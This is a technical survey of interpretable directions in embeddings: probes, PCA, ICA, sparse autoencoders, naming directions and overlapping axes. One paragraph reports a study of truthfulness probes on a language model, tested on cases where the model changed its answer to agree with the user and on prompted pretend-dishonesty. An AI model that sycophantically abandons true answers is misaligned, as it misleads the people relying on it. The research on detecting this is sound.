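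J₁ = Σᵢ (xᵢ·f − c yᵢ − b)²,

where c and b are constants fitted along with f. They then add the seed words in two ways. Each seed word joins the data as an extra word with a rating just beyond the highest or lowest real one. A second term penalises the angle between f and the seed-word axis s, which gives the objective

J = αJ₁ + (1 − α)(1 − cos(s, f)).

Low values of α worked well, such as 0.05 for GloVe.

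They used the object ratings that Grand and colleagues had collected, along with ratings of 1,160 words for complexity and 1,274 for formality. They used five-fold cross-validation, each time fitting the axis to four fifths of the words and testing it on the rest. Like Grand and colleagues, they measured the share of word pairs that the axis puts in the same order as the ratings, but they counted pairs of a test word and a training word as well as pairs of two test words. The averages for the object ratings were as follows.

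| | GloVe | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed words only | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Ratings only | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Ratings and seed axis | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Ratings, seed axis and seed words as rated words | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Random scores reached 0.49, so ratings alone were almost useless. With GloVe, the full combination beat the seed words in all 50 category-property pairings that Erk and Apidianaki had not used for tuning. The average gain was 27.3 percentage points in the fifth of pairings where seed words did worst, but only 1.7 points in the fifth where they did best. On four pairings where Grand and colleagues had found almost no correlation, such as sports by speed, seed words alone scored just below chance (0.46 to 0.48) and the combination scored between 0.78 and 0.83. For first names by gender, both scored 0.87. On complexity and formality, where the seed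 words worked well, the combination did slightly worse with GloVe and slightly better with BERT.

The measure probably exaggerates these gains. With 50 words and five folds, about 90% of the counted pairs combine a training word with a test word, and a fitted axis can reproduce its training ratings almost exactly. An axis that does so and gives every test word a middling score will order 75% of these mixed pairs correctly, and about 72% of all counted pairs, without any information about the test words. An axis built from seed words alone doesn't have this advantage. Erk and Apidianaki checked that their measure agrees closely with ordinary correlation, but only for seed-word axes.

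Their squared errors are a better guide. The ratings had a variance of 1, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. The full combination had an error of 0.7 with GloVe, so it predicted unseen ratings to some extent. Its errors of 2.0 with BERT and 1.9 with RoBERTa were worse than predicting the average.

### Classifiers and whole-vector similarity

A classifier can seem to detect a property when it only detects that items are similar. If most things with beaks are birds, for example, a classifier could find them by picking words whose vectors are near those of other birds. Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018) tested for this in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* by comparing classifiers with a method that uses only the similarity of whole vectors.

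Their data came from a survey in which people listed properties of 638 concepts. A concept may have a property that nobody listed, so they added negative examples that followed logically from other properties or that crowd workers had confirmed. They used 300-dimensional word2vec vectors and tested each word on a model trained on all the others. The similarity method averaged the vectors of the known positive examples and labelled the nearest 100 to 1,000 words as positive, using whichever number worked best for the property.

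They report F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of words the method labels positive that are positive) and recall (the share of positive words that the method labels positive). F1 depends on how common the property is in the data, so the last column below gives the F1 score for labelling every word positive, computed from their class sizes.

| Property | Similarity | Logistic regression | All positive |
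|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Used in cooking | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Has wheels | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Found in seas | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Made of wood | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Red | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Yellow | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Things with wheels are mostly vehicles, so the similarity method finds them almost as well as a classifier does. Dangerous things are more varied, and the similarity method found mainly weapons. The classifiers also labelled the rhinoceros, cocaine and hepatitis C as dangerous, and the giraffe and zebra as not dangerous. This suggests that word2vec contains information about danger beyond general similarity, although the classifier scored only 0.11 higher than labelling everything dangerous would. For red and yellow, logistic regression barely beat the equivalent baseline of labelling everything that colour, perhaps because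 texts seldom mention the colours of things.

The result for wood is misleading. Most of the negative examples were animals and food, so a classifier could succeed by separating animals and food from everything else. For danger, Sommerauer and Fokkens repeated the test on a set of words that crowd workers had judged and that was better balanced across categories. Logistic regression still scored 0.86, while similarity scored 0.61.

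### The trade-off between similarity and feature directions

Most embedding methods train for similarity, which may not be the best way to obtain accurate directions. Ager, Kuželka and Schockaert argued in *Modelling Salient Features as Directions in Fine-Tuned Semantic Spaces* (2018) that the two aims conflict. They gave the example of a plane containing grey circles and squares, where one direction stands for lightness and another for squareness. A red triangle resembles none of the others, so training for similarity places it far from them. It may then score highest on both directions, although it is neither light nor square.

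They found the same problem in a space of place types built from the tags on Flickr photographs. On a direction for "steep", "climb" and "slope", the top three places were mountain, landscape and national park. The last two probably ranked highly because they are similar to mountains. "Fence", an outlier, came near the top for several unrelated features.

Their remedy changes the embeddings themselves. For each feature, they rank the items by how strongly their descriptions are associated with words for that feature. They then find the smallest change to the items' scores that makes the scores follow this ranking. If three items should have increasing scores but have 3, 1 and 2, the nearest scores that never decrease are 2, 2 and 2. They then train a small neural network to produce new embeddings and directions that match the adjusted scores. Afterward, the places with the highest steepness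 scores were ski slope, steep slope and slope.

To measure the effect, they trained decision trees to classify items by their scores on the directions. A tree with one split uses a single direction and a threshold, so it succeeds only if that direction is accurate, whereas a tree of unlimited depth can combine many inaccurate directions. The table shows some of the F1 scores before and after the adjustment.

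| Space and task | One split | Unlimited depth |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components, newsgroup topics | 0.25 → 0.40 | 0.36 → 0.34 |
| Doc2Vec, newsgroup topics | 0.29 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.41 |
| Multidimensional scaling, film genres | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.52 → 0.51 |
| Averaged word vectors, film genres | 0.35 → 0.42 | 0.43 → 0.39 |
| Principal components, review sentiment | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.79 |

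The one-split scores support the claim that spaces trained for similarity represent features imperfectly. There is weaker evidence that improving the directions makes the space worse at representing similarity. Ager and colleagues attribute the losses in the unlimited trees to distortion of the original space, but most of the losses are small, and the evaluation did not compare similarities before and after the adjustment. The adjustment also helped little with sentiment, because the directions it improved concerned the reviews' themes, not whether they were favourable.

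### Fitting the wrong property

The main danger in fitting a direction is that it may match the labels without representing the property. This can happen by chance when there are few labels and many dimensions. If 50 words have linearly independent embeddings in 300 dimensions, any set of 50 ratings for them has a direction that reproduces it exactly. Erk and Apidianaki shuffled the ratings among the words and still found a perfect fit in every case.

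*Feature2Vec* (Derby, Miller and Devereux, 2019) learned a vector in GloVe space for each property that people had listed for a set of concepts. The model recovered about 90% of the listed properties for training words, but for new words it recovered only 35% in one dataset and 44% in the other.

A direction may also fit a different property that tends to occur with the intended one. If most of the dangerous words in the data name weapons, a direction for weapons will match the labels well. Testing on a random set of words left out of the fitting exposes a direction that fits chance patterns, but it does not expose this error, because most of the dangerous test words will name weapons too.

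Shuffled labels give a baseline for how much a probe can fit without any real relation to the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, define selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on random labels.

The ratings-only axes of Erk and Apidianaki had no selectivity on their training words because they fitted real and shuffled ratings equally well. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. For numerical ratings, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) instead uses one minus the ratio of errors, 1 − (error on real values)/(error on shuffled values). This equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 if the probe does no better on real values than on shuffled ones.

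*Probing via Prompting* (2022) assigned each distinct word a random part of speech, and the probe still predicted 74% of these labels correctly. This may be because the embeddings identify the word, which determines its label. Low selectivity, meaning that a probe predicts real labels little better than random ones, therefore does not prove that the embeddings lack the real property.

Shuffling all the labels also breaks their link with any correlate, so it cannot show whether a probe detects danger or only weapons. Shuffling the danger labels separately among the weapons and among the animals can show this, because it preserves the share of dangerous items in each group. A probe that does better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones must use something besides the group.

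*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applied this control to language models' internal states during step-by-step reasoning. The probes predicted which states would help the model answer directly. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The paper scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen helpful state above a randomly chosen unhelpful one (0.5 for guessing). All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

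A stricter test is to hold out a whole category, for example by fitting the danger axis without any animals and then checking whether it ranks animals correctly. Sommerauer and Fokkens recommend such splits for future work, since their own test left out only one word at a time.

### How well directions transfer

How well a difference-of-means direction transfers to a new category depends on its angle to the mean difference in that category. Let u be the mean difference in the category used for fitting and v the mean difference in the new one. Along the axis u/‖u‖, the new class means are ‖v‖ cos θ apart, where θ is the angle between u and v. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives this for a probe that is fitted to separate squares from circles among red shapes and then applied to blue ones. If u and v are perpendicular, the axis does not separate the new class means, and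 if they point in opposite directions, the new class means appear in reverse order along it.

Some properties have a similar direction in many settings. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) fitted probes to 16 datasets of human- and machine-written text. The probes' directions were similar within each benchmark and moderately similar across benchmarks, and the probes transferred well to new data.

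Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, used ridge probes to predict the positions of people and animals in drawings from the embeddings of the image model DINOv3. They drew scenes with the same layout parameters in two visual styles. Probes fitted to one style transferred only partly to the other. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.91 with the true positions in the style used for fitting, and 0.65 in the other. For an untrained copy of the network with random weights, the figures were 0.51 and 0.23. A probe can therefore be moderately accurate even on an untrained network, and comparing against one shows how much of the accuracy is due to training. In the trained network, the order of positions transferred better than their values. Without rescaling to the new style, the predictions were much worse than always predicting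 the average position.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied directions that separate true statements from false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe fitted to any one of five types of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. The same probes scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on cases where the model changed its answer to agree with the user. They did equally badly when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements counted as lies. A probe fitted to these pretended-dishonesty cases scored 0.28 on the ordinary statements, well below chance, which suggests that it partly tracked literal truth with the sign reversed.

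The ordinary cosine between two probes explained only 56% of the variance in how well they transferred. Ying and colleagues explained 98% with a version that takes the covariance matrix C of the test data into account,

aᵀCb / √(aᵀCa · bᵀCb).

Two probes can be compared by the correlation between their scores on the test data as well as by the cosine between their directions. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but if the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1, the scores have a correlation of 0.83. The correlation is high because the directions differ only in the second coordinate, which hardly varies. A low cosine between two fitted directions is therefore weak evidence that they measure different things.

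Ying and colleagues also fitted one probe to all the types of statement and lying together, and it did about as well on each type as the best specialised probe. So a broadly shared direction exists, although fitting probes to the narrower datasets had not found it. But the training data included examples of every type used in testing, and Ying and colleagues warn that a detector trained on varied data may still miss new kinds of deception.

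## Finding directions without labels and naming them afterwards

Methods that use seed words or ratings can find directions only for properties someone has thought to look for. An alternative is to compute directions from the embeddings alone and work out afterward what they represent. Principal component analysis finds the directions with the largest variance, and independent component analysis finds coordinates that are as statistically independent as possible. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and describes each item with only a few of them. None of these methods uses meanings to compute directions, so someone has to name a direction before it becomes an axis.

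### Principal components

For centred embeddings x₁, …, xₙ, the first principal component is the unit vector a that maximises the variance of the scores xᵢ·a, which is (1/n) Σ (xᵢ·a)². Each later component maximises this variance among unit vectors perpendicular to all earlier components. The first k components span a subspace that retains at least as much variance as any other k-dimensional subspace, so they are a natural choice for compression.

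Bolukbasi and colleagues took the first principal component of ten gendered word pairs, so their choice of pairs determined its meaning. A principal component of a whole vocabulary need not correspond to a single property. Suppose words vary in size along a = (1, 0) and in danger along b = (0.6, 0.8), so that a word with size s and danger t has the embedding sa + tb. Let s and t be independent, each with variance 1. The principal components are then as follows.

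| Component | Score | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.89, 0.45) | 0.89(s + t) | 1.6 |
| (0.45, −0.89) | 0.45(s − t) | 0.4 |

The first component runs from small and harmless to large and dangerous, and the second from small and dangerous to large and harmless. Together they preserve all the information, but neither is an axis for size or danger, because principal components have to be perpendicular and the directions for size and danger are not. The method can also mix meaningful directions that are perpendicular. If two of them have equal variance, so does every other direction in their plane, so variance doesn't distinguish the meaningful ones.

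Google's 300-dimensional word2vec vectors, trained on news text, give a real example. For 12,344 English words, there are human ratings of properties such as concreteness and valence, as well as data on word length and frequency. Each of these variables correlates reliably with at least half of the raw entries, but no correlation exceeds 0.39. Principal components concentrate the information, and five of the first seven have a plausible name:

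| Component | Closest variable | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Word frequency | 0.42 |
| 2 | Concreteness | 0.64 |
| 4 | Specificity of meaning | 0.43 |
| 5 | Valence (good or bad) | 0.50 |
| 7 | Dominance (feeling in control) | 0.38 |

Even the best match leaves 59% of the variance in the concreteness ratings unexplained. The words at one end of that component are "cynical", "pathetic", "arrogant", "laughable" and "clueless", and those at the other are "rotor", "compressor", "duct", "infuser" and "tubing". These words fit the label "abstract to concrete", but they also fit "insults to machine parts". The fourth component's name, "specificity", is weaker still, because it refers to the product of a word's length and the age at which people learn it, a measure that was devised only after the component was found to correlate about equally with both. No component after the seventh has a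 clear match, although it takes 254 components to explain 95% of the variance in the embeddings.

### Independent components

Independent component analysis usually begins by whitening the data, which means dividing each principal component's scores by their standard deviation. In the example, this gives the coordinates (s + t)/√2 and (s − t)/√2, which are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Rotating whitened data changes neither property, so we cannot use variances and correlations to find the rotation that separates size from danger. The method therefore chooses the rotation that makes each coordinate's distribution as far from normal as possible.

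This works because sums of independent variables tend to be closer to normal than the variables themselves. Suppose s and t are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The mean fourth power is 1 for s and t, 2 for (s + t)/√2, and 3 for a normal variable with the same variance. The rotation that moves the coordinates' mean fourth power furthest from 3 recovers size and danger. If s and t were both normal, every rotation would give independent normal coordinates, and the method could not find the right one. The method also does not determine the order or signs of the coordinates.

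As with classifier weights and class means, the vector used to measure a property can differ from the direction an embedding moves when that property changes. In the example, x·(1, −0.75) equals the word's size s, because (1, −0.75) has an inner product of 1 with a and 0 with b. But increasing the word's size moves its embedding along (1, 0).

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, tested whether independent components reflect something stable about meaning. They analysed fastText embeddings of 50,000 words in each of seven languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. They ran the analysis separately for each language and used translations only afterward, to match components across languages. The five best-matched components concerned first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants, and meals. Between English and Spanish,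 matched components correlated strongly and unmatched ones negligibly. Any matching procedure will find some agreement by chance, but the same procedure aligned principal components much less clearly.

Yamagiwa and his co-authors also found similar axes in fastText, BERT and five image models. Their reference image model had been trained to match images with text, which makes its agreement with word embeddings less surprising. In a smaller word embedding, they named each axis after its highest-scoring word. The word "ferrari" scored highly on the axes "cars" and "italian", and "kurosawa" on "film" and "japanese".

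A full set of independent components loses no information, since one can reverse both the whitening and the rotation. Information is lost only when one drops some of the components. Rotating k principal components may make the axes easier to name, but it doesn't change the subspace they span or the information already lost by reducing the data to k dimensions.

### Dividing the space into subspaces

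Some properties need more than one direction. For example, a language model may need to represent the previous word, which could be any word in the vocabulary. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) therefore divides the whole space into perpendicular subspaces, ideally one for each such property.

Huang and Hahn's method relies on the values of a property being mutually exclusive. Suppose that three values of one property have directions in the horizontal plane, that two values of another lie along the vertical axis, and that each point combines one value of each. The points' projections onto the horizontal plane lie on three lines, so each has close neighbours. Their projections onto a vertical plane that mixes the two properties are more scattered. Huang and Hahn search for the rotation of the space that minimises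 the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, summed over all the subspaces. They start with many small subspaces and merge any two that remain strongly dependent.

Huang and Hahn tested their method on GPT-2 Small, using tasks for which earlier research had identified the information the model relies on. They replaced the part of an activation in one subspace with the corresponding part from a different input and measured the effect on the output. If a property has its own subspace, most of the effect should come from replacing the part in that subspace. They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the effect is spread evenly and approaches 1 when it comes from a single subspace. The average was 0.71 for their method, 0.56 for clusters of sparse autoencoder directions, at most 0.38 for principal components and 0.21 for random subspaces. On some of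 the individual measures, the clusters did better than their method.

Dividing the space into perpendicular subspaces that together span it loses no information, just as keeping a full set of independent components loses none. The projections onto these subspaces add up to the identity matrix, so the parts of each vector add up to the original.

### Sparse autoencoders

The methods so far describe every item with the same directions, even though most properties are irrelevant to most items. A direction for car brands is of little use in describing noodles. A sparse autoencoder learns many more directions than the space has dimensions but uses only a few of them for each item. It computes

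z = σ(Ex + c) and x̂ = Wz + b.

The encoder matrix E and the vector c turn the embedding x into a long list of weights, and σ sets most of them to zero. The columns of W are the learned directions, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant vector b. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest weights, while other versions add a penalty such as λΣ|zⱼ| to the error. A direction is active for an item if its weight is nonzero.

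Apart from the constant b, an item's reconstruction lies in the span of its active directions, which has at most k dimensions. Different items have different active directions, so the reconstructions lie in a union of many small subspaces, and no single projection matrix produces them all. With 1,024 directions, there are about 6 × 10³⁴ ways to choose 16 active ones.

For example, the directions in a plane could be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Each item would use only the direction with which it has the largest inner product, and that inner product would be the item's weight on that direction.

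| Item | Reconstruction |
|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 0) |
| (1, 3) | (0, 3) |
| (4, 4) | (4, 4) |

The third item is the sum of the first two, but its reconstruction is not the sum of their reconstructions, so the map from items to reconstructions is not linear. The three directions span the plane, so an orthogonal projection onto their span would lose nothing. But (3, 1) and (1, 3) each lose 10% of their squared length because each reconstruction can use only one direction. A large dictionary of directions can lose information in the same way even if it spans the whole space.

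An item can have a weight of zero on a direction without being perpendicular to it. The item (3, 1) has an inner product of 2.83 with the diagonal direction, almost as large as its inner product of 3 with (1, 0), but its weight on the diagonal is zero. Setting weights to zero is therefore an unreliable way to remove a property. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead projects a document's embedding onto the span of the chosen directions and subtracts the result. The paper uses this to check explanations of why a search system matched a document to a query. Removing the directions identified as shared with the query reduced the similarity most, while removing the document's other active directions often increased it.

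Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether giving each item its own subspace helps, using embeddings of the pixels in satellite images. With the same number of directions per pixel, sparse autoencoders reconstructed these embeddings more accurately than principal or independent components did. The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoders because it leaves out the information needed to identify each pixel's active directions. Specifying 16 of 1,024 directions takes up to about 116 bits in addition to the weights.

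### How much retrieval performance survives

A dense retrieval system embeds queries and passages, then ranks the passages by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on about 8.8 million passages and 0.5 million queries embedded by the retrieval model SimLM. They repeated the searches with the autoencoders' reconstructions of the embeddings. In the table, the reciprocal rank is the average over queries of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten. Recall is the share of relevant passages in the top 1,000. The last column compares the original and reconstructed rankings on a separate set of queries.

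| Active directions | Variance lost | Reciprocal rank | Recall | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0% | 0.411 | 0.986 | 1 |
| 32 | 19.0% | 0.328 | 0.964 | 0.928 |
| 48 | 16.4% | 0.338 | 0.968 | 0.936 |
| 64 | 14.6% | 0.347 | 0.973 | 0.949 |
| 128 | 10.7% | 0.371 | 0.980 | 0.959 |

The autoencoders had 32 times as many directions as the embeddings had dimensions, so the losses come mainly from using few directions at a time. With 32 active directions, the reconstructions still put almost all the relevant passages in the top 1,000, but the reciprocal rank falls by a fifth. The rank correlation does not show this drop because it reflects the whole ranking, most of which consists of passages no user would see.

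Two other retrieval models gave similar results. With 32 active directions, reconstruction lost 21.1% of the variance for TAS-B and 19.8% for GTR-T5, and the rank correlations were about 0.86 and 0.91. With 128, the losses fell to 11.9% and 13.6%, and the correlations rose to about 0.93 and 0.96. Reconstruction was less faithful on unfamiliar texts. When Park and colleagues applied the SimLM autoencoder with 32 active directions to two medical collections, the rank correlations were 0.89 and 0.81.

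Cai and colleagues compared seven kinds of sparse autoencoder and found the same trade-off. More active directions reduced the reconstruction error and preserved more of the retrieval performance, but made individual directions less coherent. They chose a TopK autoencoder with 256 active directions, which retrieved almost as well as the original embeddings. A list of 256 names would be a poor explanation, so they present only directions that are active for both the query and the document. They also apply small neural networks to the document embeddings first, to add information about a text's purpose and the questions it answers. This lowered the reconstruction error, but some directions in an explanation may then be active only in the altered embeddings.

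Reconstruction error alone is a poor guide to which information a method preserves. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) compared several methods on embeddings from vision-language models at equal reconstruction error and found noticeable differences in how well they preserved semantic structure. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap inside the language model Qwen3-1.7B. Raising the target number of active directions from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained, but it generally brought the model's predictions closer to their original accuracy. One response is to train for the intended use, as in *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which adds a term to the training objective that pulls the sparse weights of a medical query toward those of relevant documents and away from those of irrelevant ones.

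### Certifying a reconstruction

Measurements on a sample leave open how a reconstruction will perform on new data. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a statistical guarantee for language models. They replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction and run the remaining layers as usual. Their basic inequality is

R(M) ≤ R(h) + ε + Δη.

R(M) is the original model's expected prediction loss, and R(h) is the loss when the model runs on reconstructions that use only directions found active in a calibration sample. ε is the average change in loss due to reconstruction, η is the share of new texts that need a direction missing from the calibration sample, and Δ is the width of the range of possible losses. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate the terms on the right from additional texts and add margins for sampling error. They consider the bound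 informative if it is below the loss from assigning every token equal probability.

For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, R(h) was 6.21 bits per token, ε was 0.92 and Δη was 0.05. With margins of about 0.75 for 10,000 text sequences, the bound was 7.92 bits, well below the 16.97 bits for guessing. At layer 4, ε alone was 10.4 bits, and the bound would stay at 26.3 bits even with unlimited data. No tested layer up to layer 16 could pass. Using a larger calibration sample reduced η at layer 30 from 24.7% with 0.28 million tokens to 0.3% with 2.24 million.

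Passing this test is a weak form of faithfulness, because guessing is a low standard. Layer 20 passes with enough data, yet when the model ran on that layer's reconstructions, its most likely next token matched the original model's in only 36% of cases. Even at layer 30, the figure was 67%. The guarantee also covers only predictions, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal do not extend it to the meanings of individual directions. Applying the inequality to retrieval would require replacing the prediction loss with a bounded measure of ranking errors.

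### Naming directions and testing the names

Researchers usually name a direction found without labels by looking at the items that score highest on it. Yamagiwa and colleagues used the top word, while Park and colleagues gave a language model the 30 passages that most strongly activated a direction and asked for a description of at most eight words. Some embeddings don't need this step because their entries are answers to yes/no questions and so have names from the start.

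An intruder test checks whether a direction is coherent enough to name. Park and colleagues combined the nine passages with the highest weights on a direction with one random passage on which the direction was inactive. A language model then tried to pick out the random passage, which it would do 10% of the time by guessing. It succeeded in 85.9% of cases for the autoencoder with 32 active directions and in 76.4% for the one with 128, so the autoencoder that preserved more information had less coherent directions. The model succeeded in 46% of cases when the test used the raw entries of the embeddings instead.

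Coherent directions are not evidence that training has discovered anything. Benson and colleagues compared their autoencoders with one whose directions were random and fixed, so that only the encoder learned. They counted how many of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, each direction could help to identify. The median entry of the raw embedding could help to identify 12 groups, while 88% of the trained autoencoder's directions could help to identify at most one, and most of these could identify none. The random directions were just as selective, although they left eight times as much variance unexplained. This selectivity therefore comes from sparsity. Directions that match no known concept also remain unnamed.

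To test the name itself, someone can use it to predict where the direction is active. In Cai and colleagues' version, a language model receives the name and equal numbers of sentences that do and do not activate the direction, and judges which sentences fit the name. This test can miss names that are too broad. Suppose a direction is active only for texts about weapons but is named "dangerous things". All the activating sentences fit the name. If only 2% of the other sentences concern dangers such as snakes or floods, a model that applies the name perfectly will score 99%. Deliberately including sentences about snakes and floods would expose the mistake.

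Park and colleagues tested whether people could identify a passage from its description. They showed six graduate students the names and weights of a passage's active directions, along with the passage and nine random others. The students chose the right passage in 94.3% of 600 trials. This shows that the names convey a passage's topic, but the task was fairly easy because random passages rarely share a topic. In a harder task, the students saw descriptions of a query and two passages and predicted which passage the model would rank higher. They were right in 90% to 94% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

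In these descriptions, Park and colleagues multiplied each original weight by a factor that is larger for directions active in fewer passages. For a passage about prices in the 1960s, this raised "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" from 0.90 to 5.80 and reduced "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" from 4.94 to 0. The adjusted list is better for telling passages apart, but it is not a breakdown of the embedding because it omits a direction with a large weight in the reconstruction.

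Giving a direction the wrong name doesn't change the weights, the reconstruction error or the retrieval results, so no measure of fidelity can detect the mistake, but it leads readers to false conclusions. For example, if a direction for weapons is named "danger", a rhinoceros will have a weight of zero on it, and a reader may conclude that the rhinoceros's embedding contains no information about danger. Sommerauer and Fokkens's classifiers labelled the rhinoceros as dangerous, which suggests that the embedding does contain this information.

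Names can also be too narrow, and different directions can have the same name. The query "which pathogen depends on living cells" activated a direction named "Immune system influenced by stress and lifestyle", although it mentions neither stress nor lifestyle. In the same example, Park and colleagues give the description "Definitions of concepts involving multiple components or functions" to two directions, one active in the query and the other in an incorrect passage that the model ranked highly. A reader who compared only the names would think the query and passage shared this concept, even though the active directions are different.

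## Combining several axes into one subspace

Describing animals by both size and danger takes two axes, one for each property. Such axes usually overlap because the properties people name tend to go together. People tend to call the same things soft and kind, and strong things tend to be big. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) computed 28 axes from opposite words in Gemma 3 12B. Many pairs of axes were almost perpendicular, with cosines below 0.05, but a large share had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Random directions in a space of 1,000 or more dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 or less, so chance does not explain the larger overlaps.

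Overlapping axes still span a subspace, and the projection onto it is still well defined, but it is difficult to say how much of the projected vector belongs to each axis.

### Scores and coordinates

Take u = (3, 1, 2) again, with a size axis a = (1, 0, 0) and a danger axis b = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both axes have length one, and their inner product is 0.6. The scores of u are

u·a = 3 and u·b = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

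The two axes span the plane of the first two entries, so the projection of u is (3, 1, 0). Using the scores as weights gives 3a + 2.6b = (4.56, 2.08, 0), which is too long because both scores include the part that the axes share. The correct weights are the coordinates, 2.25 and 1.25:

2.25a + 1.25b = (2.25 + 0.75, 1, 0) = (3, 1, 0).

Only b has a nonzero second entry, so its weight must be 1/0.8 = 1.25. This contributes 0.75 to the first entry and leaves 2.25 for a.

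Adding an axis can change an item's coordinates on the existing axes but not its scores, because a score depends only on the item and one axis, while a coordinate depends on the whole set. If a is the only axis, the size coordinate of u is 3, and adding b lowers it to 2.25. An item's score and coordinate on the same axis can have opposite signs. The vector (1, 2, 0) has size and danger scores of 1 and 2.2 but coordinates of −0.5 and 2.5. It lies toward the large end of the size axis, but its size coordinate is negative because its danger coordinate alone would put it farther in that direction.

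Scores are the natural choice for comparison with human ratings, because people rate an animal's size without adjusting for how dangerous it is. But when axes overlap, the squared scores can't be treated as shares of a vector's squared length. The squared scores of u add up to 15.76, while its squared length is 14.

As in the example with independent components, each coordinate is the inner product of u with a vector perpendicular to the other property's axis. These vectors are (1, −0.75, 0) for size and (0, 1.25, 0) for danger. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates the same construction with the features "cat" and "happy".

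### The pseudo-inverse

If the axes are the columns of a matrix B, the coordinates of x are c = (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀx. The vector Bᵀx contains the scores, and BᵀB contains the inner products between the axes. Multiplying the scores by (BᵀB)⁻¹ corrects them for overlap between the axes. In the example, the first row of (BᵀB)⁻¹ is (1.5625, −0.9375), so the first coordinate is 1.5625 × 3 − 0.9375 × 2.6 = 2.25.

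For independent axes, the matrix (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ is the pseudo-inverse of B, written B⁺. If one axis is a combination of the others, BᵀB has no inverse, and infinitely many lists of coordinates give the same projected vector. The pseudo-inverse still exists and gives the list with the smallest sum of squares, and BB⁺ is still the orthogonal projection onto the span.

Suppose we add (0, 1, 0) to a and b as a third axis. The subspace, the projection of u and its scores on a and b stay the same. But the coordinates on a and b change from 2.25 and 1.25 to 2.22 and 1.30, and the coordinate on the new axis is −0.04. The weights 3, 0 and 1 would rebuild the projection equally well. When axes are redundant, a coordinate therefore depends partly on the rule for choosing among equivalent sets of weights.

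Axes that are almost dependent cause a different problem. If b is replaced with (0.99, 0.141, 0), which is nearly parallel to a, the coordinates of (3, 1, 0) become −4.02 and 7.09, and those of (3, 1.1, 0) become −4.72 and 7.80. Moving the point by 0.1 changes each coordinate by about 0.7 but moves the projected vector by only 0.1, so the coordinates are damaged far more than the projection. A matrix that behaves like this is ill-conditioned. Its condition number is the largest factor by which it stretches a list of coordinates, divided by the smallest. For two axes of length one, this is 2 if their cosine is 0.6 and about 14 if it is 0.99.

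### Making the axes perpendicular

One can avoid the distinction between scores and coordinates by replacing the axes with perpendicular ones that span the same subspace. The usual method, Gram–Schmidt, keeps the first axis, subtracts from the second its projection onto the first, and rescales the remainder to length one. Each later axis loses its projection onto all the earlier ones. The result depends on the order:

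| Order | New axes | Scores of u |
|---|---|---|
| Size, then danger | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 3 and 1 |
| Danger, then size | (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 2.6 and 1.8 |

In both rows, the squared scores add up to 10, the squared length of the projection. But size accounts for 90% of that total if it comes first and 32% if it comes second. The second axis also loses its original meaning. In the first row, it stands for the part of danger unrelated to size. The last of 28 axes would stand for what remains of a property after subtracting everything it shares with the other 27, which few people could interpret.

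A symmetric version avoids the choice of order by using the columns of B(BᵀB)^(−1/2). In the example, these are (0.95, −0.32, 0) and (0.32, 0.95, 0). Each has a cosine of 0.95 with its original axis, so both meanings shift a little instead of one shifting a lot.

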